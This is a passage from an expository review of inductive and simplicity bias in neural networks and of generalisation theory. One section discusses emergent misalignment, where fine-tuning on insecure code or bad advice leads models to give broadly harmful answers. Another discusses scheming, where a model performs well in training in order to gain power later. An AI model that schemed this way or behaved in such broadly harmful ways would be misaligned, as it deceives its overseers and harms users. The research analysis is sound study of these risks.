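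Both experiments used targets that a simple function can partly match, which is not possible with parity. The k-parity of a hidden set of k input bits is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. With random inputs, knowing all but one of those bits gives no information about the label, so a network cannot reach the rule by learning simpler ones first.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained a multilayer perceptron (an ordinary fully connected network) and a small GPT-type transformer on parities of half the bits of a d-bit input. With 8,000 training examples, both reliably learned parities with d = 16. The examples cover only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, and a network could have fitted them by memorising the labels, so both have a bias towards parity over memorisation.

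When the sample grew to 80,000 examples and training stayed at 10,000 steps, the perceptron improved enough to learn parities with d = 22, but the transformer got worse. The table gives the transformer's accuracy for d = 18, both with a fixed number of steps and with a number proportional to the sample size.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
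|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the sample within 10,000 steps. With 80,000 examples, it had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps but learned the rule perfectly within 100,000. Its failure after 10,000 steps therefore reflects slow progress and not a preference for another final rule. Longer training did not remove the slowdown altogether. For d = 22, the transformer reached a training accuracy of 90.4 per cent with 24,000 examples and only 77.1 per cent with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps.

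Paren also replaced some labels with wrong ones. The transformer handled this noise better than the perceptron, which often memorised the wrong labels, but the perceptron did better on long parities. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in the transformer, with simplicity measured by the number of bits. However, the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate, and dropout and weight decay, which the perceptron lacked. Any of these could have contributed.

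### How an early rule blocks a later one

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and two features predict it perfectly, the first with value 3y and the second with value y. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs 3w₁y + w₂y. Under squared loss, gradient descent from zero moves w₁ three times as fast as w₂ and stops at (0.3, 0.1), where the error is zero. The second feature contributes only a tenth of the output, although on its own it would have reached a weight of 1. If the first feature reverses its sign on new data, the output becomes −0.8y and every prediction is wrong.

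The imbalance is far greater if each weight is a square, w = u², as in the earlier example of matrix factorisation. With both weights starting at one millionth, w₁ grows to about 1/3 while w₂ reaches only about 0.00007. The second weight then stops growing because no error is left. Even if new examples brought the error back, w₂ would grow slowly at first, because the slope of the loss in u₂ is proportional to u₂, which is still tiny. A network can therefore be slow to learn a feature it has barely used, even after its first rule starts to fail.

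Logistic loss never removes the error completely, but the effect is similar. An example's influence on the gradient is 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the output multiplied by the label. This influence falls from 0.5 when m = 0 to about 0.001 when m = 7. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) called the resulting neglect of other features gradient starvation.

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how far this neglect can go. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. Randomising the photographs in the test images did not change the trained networks' accuracy, but randomising the digits reduced it to chance. As Paren recounts, they also found that simplicity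 bias could harm generalisation when the simpler feature was less predictive, and that neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs reliably fixed the problem.

An imperfect feature leaves some error, so starvation cannot fully explain these cases. The network may also memorise the examples that its simple rule gets wrong. Paren's data included five short parities that each matched the label 60 per cent of the time and one longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both the perceptron and the transformer fitted almost all the training data, but they mostly failed to use the longer parity once it had ten or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, which made memorisation impossible, the perceptron improved but the transformer often got worse. Preventing memorisation is not enough if the network still learns the better rule too slowly.

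### When more data changes the rule

Whether a network abandons an imperfect simple rule may depend on how many examples contradict it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict the point of change from description length. Their idealised learner picks the rule p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of examples and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that the rule wastes compared with the true probabilities. A simple rule starts with a lower cost, but its cost may rise faster as examples accumulate. The learner switches from a simple to a complex rule at

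N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

For example, if a rule about colour takes 100 bits and wastes 0.30 bits per label, and a rule about shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05, the learner switches from colour to shape at 3,600 examples. If both rules predict every label perfectly, neither wastes any bits, and the learner prefers the simpler one at every sample size. This agrees with the experiment in which networks used the digits and ignored the photographs.

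Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. The digits also had colours that were partly correlated with the label. In another version, each image carried a faint watermark along one edge. The watermarks were highly predictive, but a network had to memorise many of them to use them. The researchers trained networks on samples of different sizes, then scrambled one feature at a time in the test images to find which one each network relied on.

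With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. They needed less data to switch when colour was less reliable. In the watermark version, networks relied on shape at intermediate sample sizes and on watermarks at larger ones, and they needed more data to switch when there were more watermark patterns. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, but the networks changed gradually, while the formula predicts a sudden switch.

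In the first version, more data therefore made the networks more likely to use a feature that would still work in a new setting, but in the second it made them less likely to do so. A fixed simplicity penalty can produce both results because its influence shrinks relative to the evidence as the sample grows.

The researchers estimated the description length of each rule by training networks on growing samples in which only one feature was informative, then adding up the extra loss before the network had learned to use that feature. A rule is short by this measure if the network can learn it from few examples, so the description lengths do not come from a language independent of the networks. The correlation is impressive, and it is good evidence that the ease of learning each feature separately predicts which one a network will use when they compete. It is much weaker evidence that networks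 minimise description length in any more general sense.

### Texture and shape

Ordinary photographs also contain competing features, such as an animal's outline and the texture of its fur. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes some of the resulting images, including a cat with elephant skin and a bear made of aluminium cans.

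The test has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of 16 shape classes with 16 texture classes. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* explains that an answer counts as shape-consistent if it names the object whose outline the image shows, as texture-consistent if it names the source of the texture, and otherwise as neither. Of the answers that matched either shape or texture, about 96 per cent of people's were shape-consistent, compared with 22 per cent of those from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on photographs repainted with unrelated textures, that figure rose to 81 per cent.

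Researchers still disagree about what causes texture bias. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that it comes from the architecture of feedforward convolutional networks and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in the title of a conference abstract, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, which claims that changing what a network sees during training can make its vision shape-based. The result with repainted photographs shows that training data can reverse the choice between texture and shape in at least one convolutional network. Kayyam could still be right about the ability to recognise an object by its overall shape, which a choice between cues does not measure directly.

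The difference between choice and ability also makes texture-bias percentages harder to interpret. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a texture bias of 44 per cent for five leading networks on images with outlines but no shading. On average, these networks named the right shape in 35 per cent of trials and the right texture in 27 per cent, so they chose shape more often. People told to go by shape were right 87 per cent of the time, and those told to go by texture were right 56 per cent. The networks received no such instructions, so the two tests are not identical, but the networks' combined score of about 61 per cent is still well below the human score for shape alone.

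A study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested the cues separately instead of making them conflict. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they compared people with more than 200 networks of various designs, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed the large outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes. Because a silhouette has no competing texture, a preference for texture when both cues are present cannot fully explain this weakness.

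### Teaching the rule before the exceptions

If an early rule can block a later one, the order of the examples should affect which rule a learner ends up with. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, with a task much like the three-bit example. Participants learned to classify drawings of eight bugs as good or bad. The bugs differed in three features, each with two possible values. A rule about one feature gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions.

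Each of the 207 participants saw 240 bugs in five blocks. One group saw rule-following bugs and exceptions mixed in constant proportions. Another began with only rule-following bugs and saw more exceptions with each block, and a third had the reverse order. Each bug appeared the same number of times overall in every group. For each participant, the researchers also trained a small ReLU network on the same sequence, with small starting weights and random noise in its hidden units.

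In the mixed group, people got 44 per cent of the exceptions right in the first block, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The networks also scored below chance. Both were applying the simple rule to bugs that did not follow it. The linearised network in the example above similarly made a correct prediction worse at first. The table gives the share of learners whose final answers best matched the full rule, including the exceptions.

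| Order of examples | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then exceptions | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Mixed throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions first, then rule | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The group that saw exceptions last might have done better only because it had seen them recently. The researchers checked this in the networks by adding an identical mixed block at the end of every sequence. Starting with the rule still improved accuracy on exceptions by 4.0 percentage points over mixed training, compared with 6.3 points without the extra block. The disadvantage of starting with the exceptions disappeared, so forgetting had probably caused it.

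Rubruck and colleagues use compression to explain the remaining benefit. A network that learns a one-feature rule represents the eight bugs almost entirely along one dimension, and the features it has discarded produce only weak gradients. The exceptions still cause errors, but the paths through which those errors could change the network are weak. Concentrating the exceptions late in training puts more pressure on the network to recover the discarded features.

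A second experiment tested this explanation by changing what the learners knew at the start. Half of them first practised on other bugs with a one-feature rule, and the rest with a rule that depended on two features together. After this practice, the networks' representations had an effective dimension of 1.09 in the one-feature group and 2.93 in the two-feature group. Starting with the rule then improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after one-feature practice but only 1.8 points after two-feature practice. When the researchers froze the hidden layer to keep its representations fixed, the benefit was about 11 points in both groups. Compression in the hidden layer therefore probably caused the difference between the groups.

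The evidence for the same mechanism in people is less direct, because the researchers could not observe how participants represented the bugs and had to rely on signs such as reaction times. Among 1,027 new participants, the curriculum also helped more with exceptions after one-feature practice, but this difference was fairly small (p = 0.020).

An order-based learner would return the same hypothesis for all three sequences, because they contain the same examples. The networks did not, but many had yet to fit all eight bugs when training stopped, so their answers may not have been final. Paren found another effect of order, with the transformer learning parities best when it spent the first 90 per cent of training on only 8,000 of the 80,000 available examples. This curriculum did not sort examples by difficulty, so repetition alone can help a network learn a rule faster.

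### Broad and narrow misbehaviour in language models

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code that didn't disclose the security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in smaller open models with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of some models' answers to unrelated questions were harmful.

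A model trained on bad medical advice could learn at least two rules. It could give harmful advice only on medical questions, or it could give harmful answers in general. Both rules fit the training data because every question in it is medical. The narrow rule may seem more natural because it changes less of the model's behaviour, and experts surveyed before the first results came out did not predict the broad one.

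Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, showed that a model can learn the narrow rule. They added a penalty for changing the model's answers to questions outside the training domain, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally. They then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways:

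- **Efficiency:** for a weight change of a given size, the broad solution achieved a lower loss on the harmful training data.
- **Stability:** random disturbances to the weight change raised the loss of the narrow solution more. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution moved towards the broad one.
- **Influence on ordinary text:** pushing the model's internal activity in the broad direction changed its predictions on pre-training text more than pushing it in the narrow direction.

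Efficiency is the closest link between these results and the earlier theory. In a linear model, gradient descent reaches the solution nearest its starting point among those that fit the data. Here the starting point is a model already trained on a huge amount of text. If that model already has an internal direction for harmful behaviour in general, a small movement along it may fit the new data. The narrow rule needs the same change plus a condition that limits it to medicine, so it can require a larger change in the weights even though it affects fewer answers.

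This explanation fits all three measurements, but large language models are not linear in their weights, and the researchers compared particular solutions rather than every possible narrow one. The influence on ordinary text also describes the model after pre-training, so it does not by itself explain why pre-training produced such a direction. The most direct evidence is that the model moved back towards the broad solution after the penalty was removed, since this shows which solution ordinary training moves towards when it can reach both.

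### Counting possible schemers

No one has made a comparable measurement for a much-discussed possibility, that training could produce a schemer. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses this word for a model that understands that it is in training and performs well in order to gain power later. A schemer and an honest model could behave identically on all the training data, so the choice between them would depend on inductive bias. One of Carlsmith's main reasons to take schemers seriously is a counting argument:

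1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to perform well in training, such as doing the assigned task or obtaining reward.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good performance in training would help it to pursue most of them later.
3. There are therefore many more possible schemers than non-schemers that perform well in training.
4. So, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

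Carlsmith finds a weaker version of this argument more persuasive than the strict one. On that version, the large number of suitable goals is a reason to give schemers substantial probability until we know more about how training selects among models. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for advanced, goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained with standard methods.

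Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Far more of the functions that fit a training set fail on new data than succeed, so counting them would predict that trained networks almost always fail on new data, but they often succeed. The mistake is to treat every hypothesis as equally likely when training gives some far more weight than others. Even before training, the perceptron with three random weights strongly favoured some of the functions that fit the training set.

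Belrose and Pope's reply defeats the strict argument, but it does not show that schemers are unlikely. The total probability of a group of hypotheses is their number times their average probability, so a large enough group can outweigh a few hypotheses that are individually much more probable. Complex functions did so in the tanh networks with large initial weights. A defender of the counting argument could also count weight settings instead of functions. The comparison would then depend on how much of weight space leads to each kind of model under training, which nobody has estimated.

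The weaker version does not assume equal probabilities, so the comparison with generalisation is a less serious objection to it. Its strength depends on how little we know about the relevant biases. Some might favour schemers. If almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, training can settle on whichever is easiest to represent. Others might work against schemers, since planning to perform well for the sake of a distant goal takes more computation than aiming only to perform well.

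Whether a model becomes a schemer could also depend on the order in which it learns things. If it learns to pursue the assigned task before it understands that it is in training, it may perform so well that little error remains to push it towards scheming. But an early goal that only roughly matches the task would leave some error, which scheming could then remove. The experiments with digits, parities and bugs show that whether an early rule persists depends on the remaining errors and on how easily the network can learn an alternative. It is not known how much error a model's early goal would leave, or how easily the model could learn to scheme.

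## How inductive bias enters generalisation theory

Generalisation theorists look for guarantees that a hypothesis's training error is close to its error on new data. The classical guarantees depend on how many patterns the hypothesis class can fit. A 2016 experiment showed that such guarantees cannot explain the success of large neural networks, and theorists have since tried to base guarantees on which hypotheses a learner prefers.

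### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the networks again. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay.

| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
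|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Inception (convolutional) | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | true | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | true | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | random | 100.0% | 10.48% |

Inception reached zero training error on images randomly labelled with ten classes. This rules out the explanation that it generalises because training can reach only a small, simple class of the hypotheses its weights can express. In a simple enough class, training error is close to true error for every hypothesis at once, whatever the source of the labels, a property called uniform convergence. With random labels, the error on new images has to be about 90 per cent, so the training error would have been about 90 per cent too.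 Any guarantee that depends only on the network, the training procedure and the sample size must therefore allow a gap of about 90 percentage points between training error and true error, even when the labels are true.

This applies to guarantees based on VC dimension, on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, and on uniform stability, which measures the most a learner's predictions could change if one training example were replaced. Explicit regularisers do not explain generalisation either, since data augmentation and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

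The experiment leaves open explanations that involve the labels. Training Inception may favour certain hypotheses, and one of these may happen to fit the true labels, while random labels can be fitted only by a hypothesis that training would otherwise be unlikely to produce. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

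### A guarantee that works with any prior

A simple theorem gives a guarantee that depends on the hypothesis as well as on the class. It applies when the class is countable, meaning its members can be listed, and the n training examples are independent.

1. Fix a hypothesis h before seeing the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
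2. Choose a prior P, also before seeing the sample, and allow the guarantee for h to fail with probability δP(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) gives the margin t = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).
3. The probability that the guarantee fails for at least one hypothesis is no more than the sum of these allowances. The prior sums to at most 1, so the total is at most δ.
4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee therefore holds for every hypothesis at once, including whichever one the learner returns.

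If the prior P comes from a code, a hypothesis with a b-bit description has probability 2⁻ᵇ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.083 for 1,000 bits and 0.263 for 10,000 bits. Beyond about 144,000 bits, the margin exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Inception's 1.65 million weights take about 53 million bits at 32 bits each, so the theorem is useful only if the network has a far shorter description.

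No choice of prior gives a misleading guarantee for random labels. The hypotheses that fit a labelling of 50,000 images in ten classes have a total prior probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, averaged over all labellings. Any hypothesis that fits a random labelling therefore almost certainly has a margin above 1.

As Wilson stresses, the learner need not use the prior, and the prior need not include the true function. Suppose a prior gives probability one half to a rule that classifies photographs by the colour of their top-left pixel. That rule's margin is then only 0.006. The guarantee is correct, but it establishes only that a rule with a high training error will also do badly on new photographs. A prior is useful if it gives high probability to hypotheses that turn out to fit, and the theorem does not identify such a prior. No one can raise a hypothesis's prior probability after seeing that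 it fits, because the proof requires the prior to be independent of the sample.

Among hypotheses with no training errors, the one with the highest prior has the smallest margin. A learner that picks the hypothesis in the version space with the lowest guaranteed error is therefore order-based, if it breaks ties by a fixed rule. But the guarantee holds for every hypothesis in the version space, regardless of how the learner chooses among them, so a network can benefit from a good prior even if it doesn't choose the hypothesis that the prior ranks highest.

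### Preferring simpler classes

Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, applies the same idea to whole classes. The designer arranges the hypotheses in a sequence of classes, such as polynomial boundaries of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. Class k has a finite VC dimension dₖ and a weight wₖ, and the weights sum to at most 1. The learner returns the hypothesis that minimises

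training error + c·√((dₖ + ln(1/wₖ) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where c is a constant and k is the class with the smallest penalty among those that contain the hypothesis. If every class has just one member, only the weights distinguish the penalties, and they play the part of the prior in the countable case.

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg uses this method to justify a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. Simplicity here means the low VC dimension of a class. It is not a property of single hypotheses, and a class of ten very complicated functions is simple in this sense. The class of curves sin(αx) is not, because its VC dimension is infinite even though it has only one parameter. The argument has two premises:

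1. To have certain guarantees for a complex collection of hypotheses, a learner must trade fit for simplicity.
2. Learners should aim to have those guarantees.

The returned hypothesis has two guarantees. Its training error estimates its true error to within a margin that depends on its class. Its true error is also close to the lowest in the whole collection, within a margin that depends on which class contains the best hypothesis.

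The case for the second premise is that the possible gain is large and the possible loss small. Take 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05. Compared with minimising training error over the largest class, the margin is 44 per cent smaller if the best hypothesis is in class 25 and 2 per cent larger if it is only in class 100. A user whose sequence puts the best hypothesis late will probably notice, because the learner will either return a hypothesis with a high training error or go far down the sequence to find one that fits. The user can then choose a different sequence.

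Sterkenburg acknowledges that the first premise is not a theorem, but he proves that minimising training error alone fails to give the second guarantee when the whole collection has infinite VC dimension. For any large enough sample size n, he constructs a problem with 2n equally likely inputs and a third of the labels wrong. The learner memorises wrong labels on inputs it has seen only once, and with probability above 1/45 its error exceeds that of a chosen hypothesis by at least 1/48.

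This does not show that a learner must trade fit for simplicity. The guarantee about training error holds for every hypothesis in the collection at once, so it also covers learners that ignore the penalty, although they may return hypotheses with useless margins. To obtain the other guarantee, a learner could minimise training error separately in each of the 100 classes and keep the candidate with the lowest error on 10,000 held-out examples. With probability at least 0.95, the chosen candidate's true error would be within about 0.04 of the best candidate's. This learner adapts to the class that suits the problem without penalising complexity. Sterkenburg mentions the related method of cross-validation as a possible exception, and suggests that the conclusion might then be only that learners must proceed as if they were trading fit for simplicity.

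The argument about gains and losses also works for any sequence of classes. It supports trying some small class first, but it would equally support starting with an odd collection of functions. The designer still has to choose the sequence using knowledge of the problem.

Neither premise helps explain networks that fit noisy labels perfectly. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, no hypothesis can match more than 90 per cent of new labels on average. A network with no training errors therefore has a gap of at least 0.1 between its training error and its expected error on new labels, however large the sample. Yet such networks often predict well, a phenomenon Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation.

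### PAC-Bayes and compression

McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. They extend the countable theorem to learners that draw a hypothesis at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the sample. Apart from a small logarithmic term, the bounds replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P, Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

For a posterior sampler, this divergence equals ln(1/P(V)), where P(V) is the total prior of the version space. In the earlier perceptron example with Gaussian weights, the three fitting functions have a total prior of 6.3 per cent, so the divergence is 2.8. For the single function "x1", with a prior of 2.7 per cent, it is 3.6. A learner can thus have a good guarantee when many hypotheses fit, even if none is very probable by itself. Mingard and colleagues use a version of this bound, in which a prior that suits the data leads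 to a lower expected error.

Wilson describes a simple way to compute a guarantee for a trained network, which is to compress the network to a file of C bits and substitute C ln 2 + 2 ln C for ln(1/P(h)). He cites a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6 per cent, with probability at least 95 per cent. Under the countable theorem, even a network with no training errors would have to compress to less than 4,000 bits to get the same bound.

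Researchers have extended these methods to language models. *Requential Coding* (2026) compares models of several sizes, each trained once through 2 billion tokens (pieces of words). The guarantees improved with model size, as did the loss on new text. The previous best guarantees came from rounding weights to 4 bits, and even an idealised version of that method was competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. The new guarantees apply to student models that learn from other models' output, while the losses on new text come from models trained on real text.

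*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers further training on tasks whose answers a program can check. The description only needs to cover the change in the weights, because the pretrained model can be part of the prior. For rewards between 0 and 1, a change described in 1,000 bits and 10,000 tasks would give a margin of about 0.19 under the countable theorem. Such a guarantee applies to performance on new tasks of the same kind and does not explain how the pretrained model acquired its abilities.

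### Where uniform convergence fails

After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to restrict uniform convergence to the hypotheses that training reaches on real data, usually by measuring the size of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on five-layer networks trained one example at a time on MNIST digits. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the weights moved further from their starting values with more examples. With 16 times as much data, test error would fall by more than two-thirds, while the bounds would become at least 6.6 times as large. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

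Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a linear problem in which no bound of this type can work. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a signal and D coordinates of Gaussian noise, where D is much larger than the number of examples. The learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each example.

1. The signal weights add up across the examples. On a new input, they contribute 4 to the output in the direction of the correct label.
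2. The noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. A new input's noise is unrelated to this sum and typically changes the output by about 1 if D is 1,000 times the sample size. The prediction is therefore almost always right.
3. On a training example, the noise matches its own contribution to the weights and adds about 32. The output is about 36 in the correct direction, so the learner makes no training errors.
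4. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels. The noise contributes −32 instead, the output is about −28, and the learned hypothesis gets every altered example wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered sample is as likely as the original. Uniform convergence has to hold for every hypothesis the learner might return, on every sample outside a small excluded set. Whatever set we exclude, some learned hypothesis and its altered sample both remain. That hypothesis has error 1 on the altered sample but true error close to 0, so any uniform convergence bound must be close to 1. This remains true if we consider only hypotheses that the learner returns and that have tiny test errors, and if the margin can differ between hypotheses.

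Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to separate two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point, even though its error on new points was small. This is consistent with the theorem that finite VC dimension is necessary for PAC learning because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, a condition can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

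The error is higher on the altered sample than on new data, which is a harmless mismatch. The argument would not apply to a bound that limited only how far the error on new data exceeds the error on the sample, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that it does apply to PAC-Bayes bounds. They leave open whether uniform convergence could explain generalisation when training uses an explicit regulariser such as weight decay.

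Compression avoids the difficulty by changing the hypothesis. If we set the noise weights in the linear example to zero, the classifier has very few parameters and a good guarantee, but it is no longer the one that training produced. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks similarly learn a simple overall boundary with many tiny fluctuations, which compression removes. The guarantee is useful to anyone who deploys the compressed network, but it explains the original network's success only if we can also show that the two nearly always agree on new data.

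### Do soft preferences explain large networks?

Wilson argues that the random-label experiment never required a new theory, because the countable and PAC-Bayes bounds do not loosen just because the hypothesis class is large. His penalised polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, yet it gives sensible curves on structured data. A Gaussian process can also fit CIFAR-10 perfectly with some labels altered and still predict reasonably well, so this behaviour is not unique to neural networks.

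Wilson gives a similar account of double descent, in which test error falls as a network grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. His account uses effective dimension, the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the curvatures λ of the loss, where α is a fixed constant. With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1, the effective dimension is about 2, because the data hardly constrain the third direction. In an experiment with a convolutional network, effective dimension and test error fell together during the second descent. Wilson argues that once many weight settings fit perfectly, adding parameters enlarges the flat regions, whose solutions are easier to compress.

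Experiments by Finzi and colleagues (2021), which Wilson cites, also provide direct evidence for soft preferences over hard limits. Networks with a soft preference for a symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did significantly better when the symmetry held only approximately or not at all.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Wilson's explanation relies on an assumption that the classical theory does not need. The classical theorem connects the simplicity of a hypothesis class to a small generalisation gap, whichever hypotheses perform well. A bound based on description length is tight only if the hypotheses that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. In their view, calling a preference for compressible hypotheses "Occam's razor" makes an assumption about the problem look like a general principle of method.

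Wilson is right that the theorem covers single hypotheses and needs no assumption about the truth. Once someone has compressed a particular network, the guarantee follows from its short description. But the theorem does not explain why a short hypothesis fits photographs. Wilson's explanation is that real data and neural networks both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, as Goldblum and colleagues found for several kinds of data.

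Sterkenburg and colleagues point to narrower answers. Batterman and Woodward (2025), for example, argue that networks succeed on images because images have particular statistical patterns, including power-law scaling, that networks can exploit. Teney and colleagues (2025) find the simplicity bias of ReLU networks nearly optimal for image classification but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. This suggests that how useful a simplicity bias is depends on the type of data, although convolutional networks did well on the tables that Goldblum and colleagues tried.

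Wilson also endorses the volume hypothesis, and holds that networks can generalise reasonably well without the optimiser's bias. The experiments with binary weights only partly support this, because training still gave a clear advantage.

### Measuring a task's bias in bits

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, estimate how much bias a task requires beyond what the training data supply. They draw hypotheses at random from those fitted to the training data and define the required bias as

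−log₂ Pr(test error ≤ ε),

where ε is the target error. In the three-bit example, eight functions fit the sample. If only "x1" is good enough and all eight are equally likely, the task requires 3 bits. Among the two conjunctions that fit, it requires only 1 bit, because the restriction has already supplied the other 2.

For real tasks, good hypotheses may be too rare to find by sampling. Boopathy and colleagues therefore measure the test errors of the hypotheses they sample, fit a variant of the chi-squared distribution to those errors, and use its tail to estimate the probability of reaching the target. They do this for a very flexible kernel method and for nine-layer fully connected networks trained by gradient descent from different random starts.

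| Task | Kernel hypotheses | Network hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 bits | 1.0 bits |
| MNIST digits | 2,568 bits | 37.6 bits |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,670 bits | 327.3 bits |
| Omniglot characters, one example each | 2,857 bits | 1,925.6 bits |

Choosing a network instead of the kernel method supplies about 2,530 of the bits that MNIST requires, but only about a third of the bits that Omniglot requires. In Omniglot, the learner must recognise new characters after seeing one example of each, and nothing in an ordinary network's design reflects that structure. The network figures include the biases of both gradient descent and the architecture, because training produced the sampled hypotheses.

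The estimates depend heavily on the fitted tail. A requirement of 37.6 bits means that about one hypothesis in 200 billion reaches the target, and sampling could not come close to confirming a requirement of 2,670 bits. For the kernel method, the researchers also stopped the computation before it fully converged, so some sampled hypotheses may not fit the training data exactly.

The number of bits required also depends on the target error. With the same network hypotheses, matching the published error of DenseNet, a strong convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 takes 7.2 bits, compared with 327.3 for the target in the table. Comparisons are therefore meaningful only for a stated set of hypotheses, training sample and target error.
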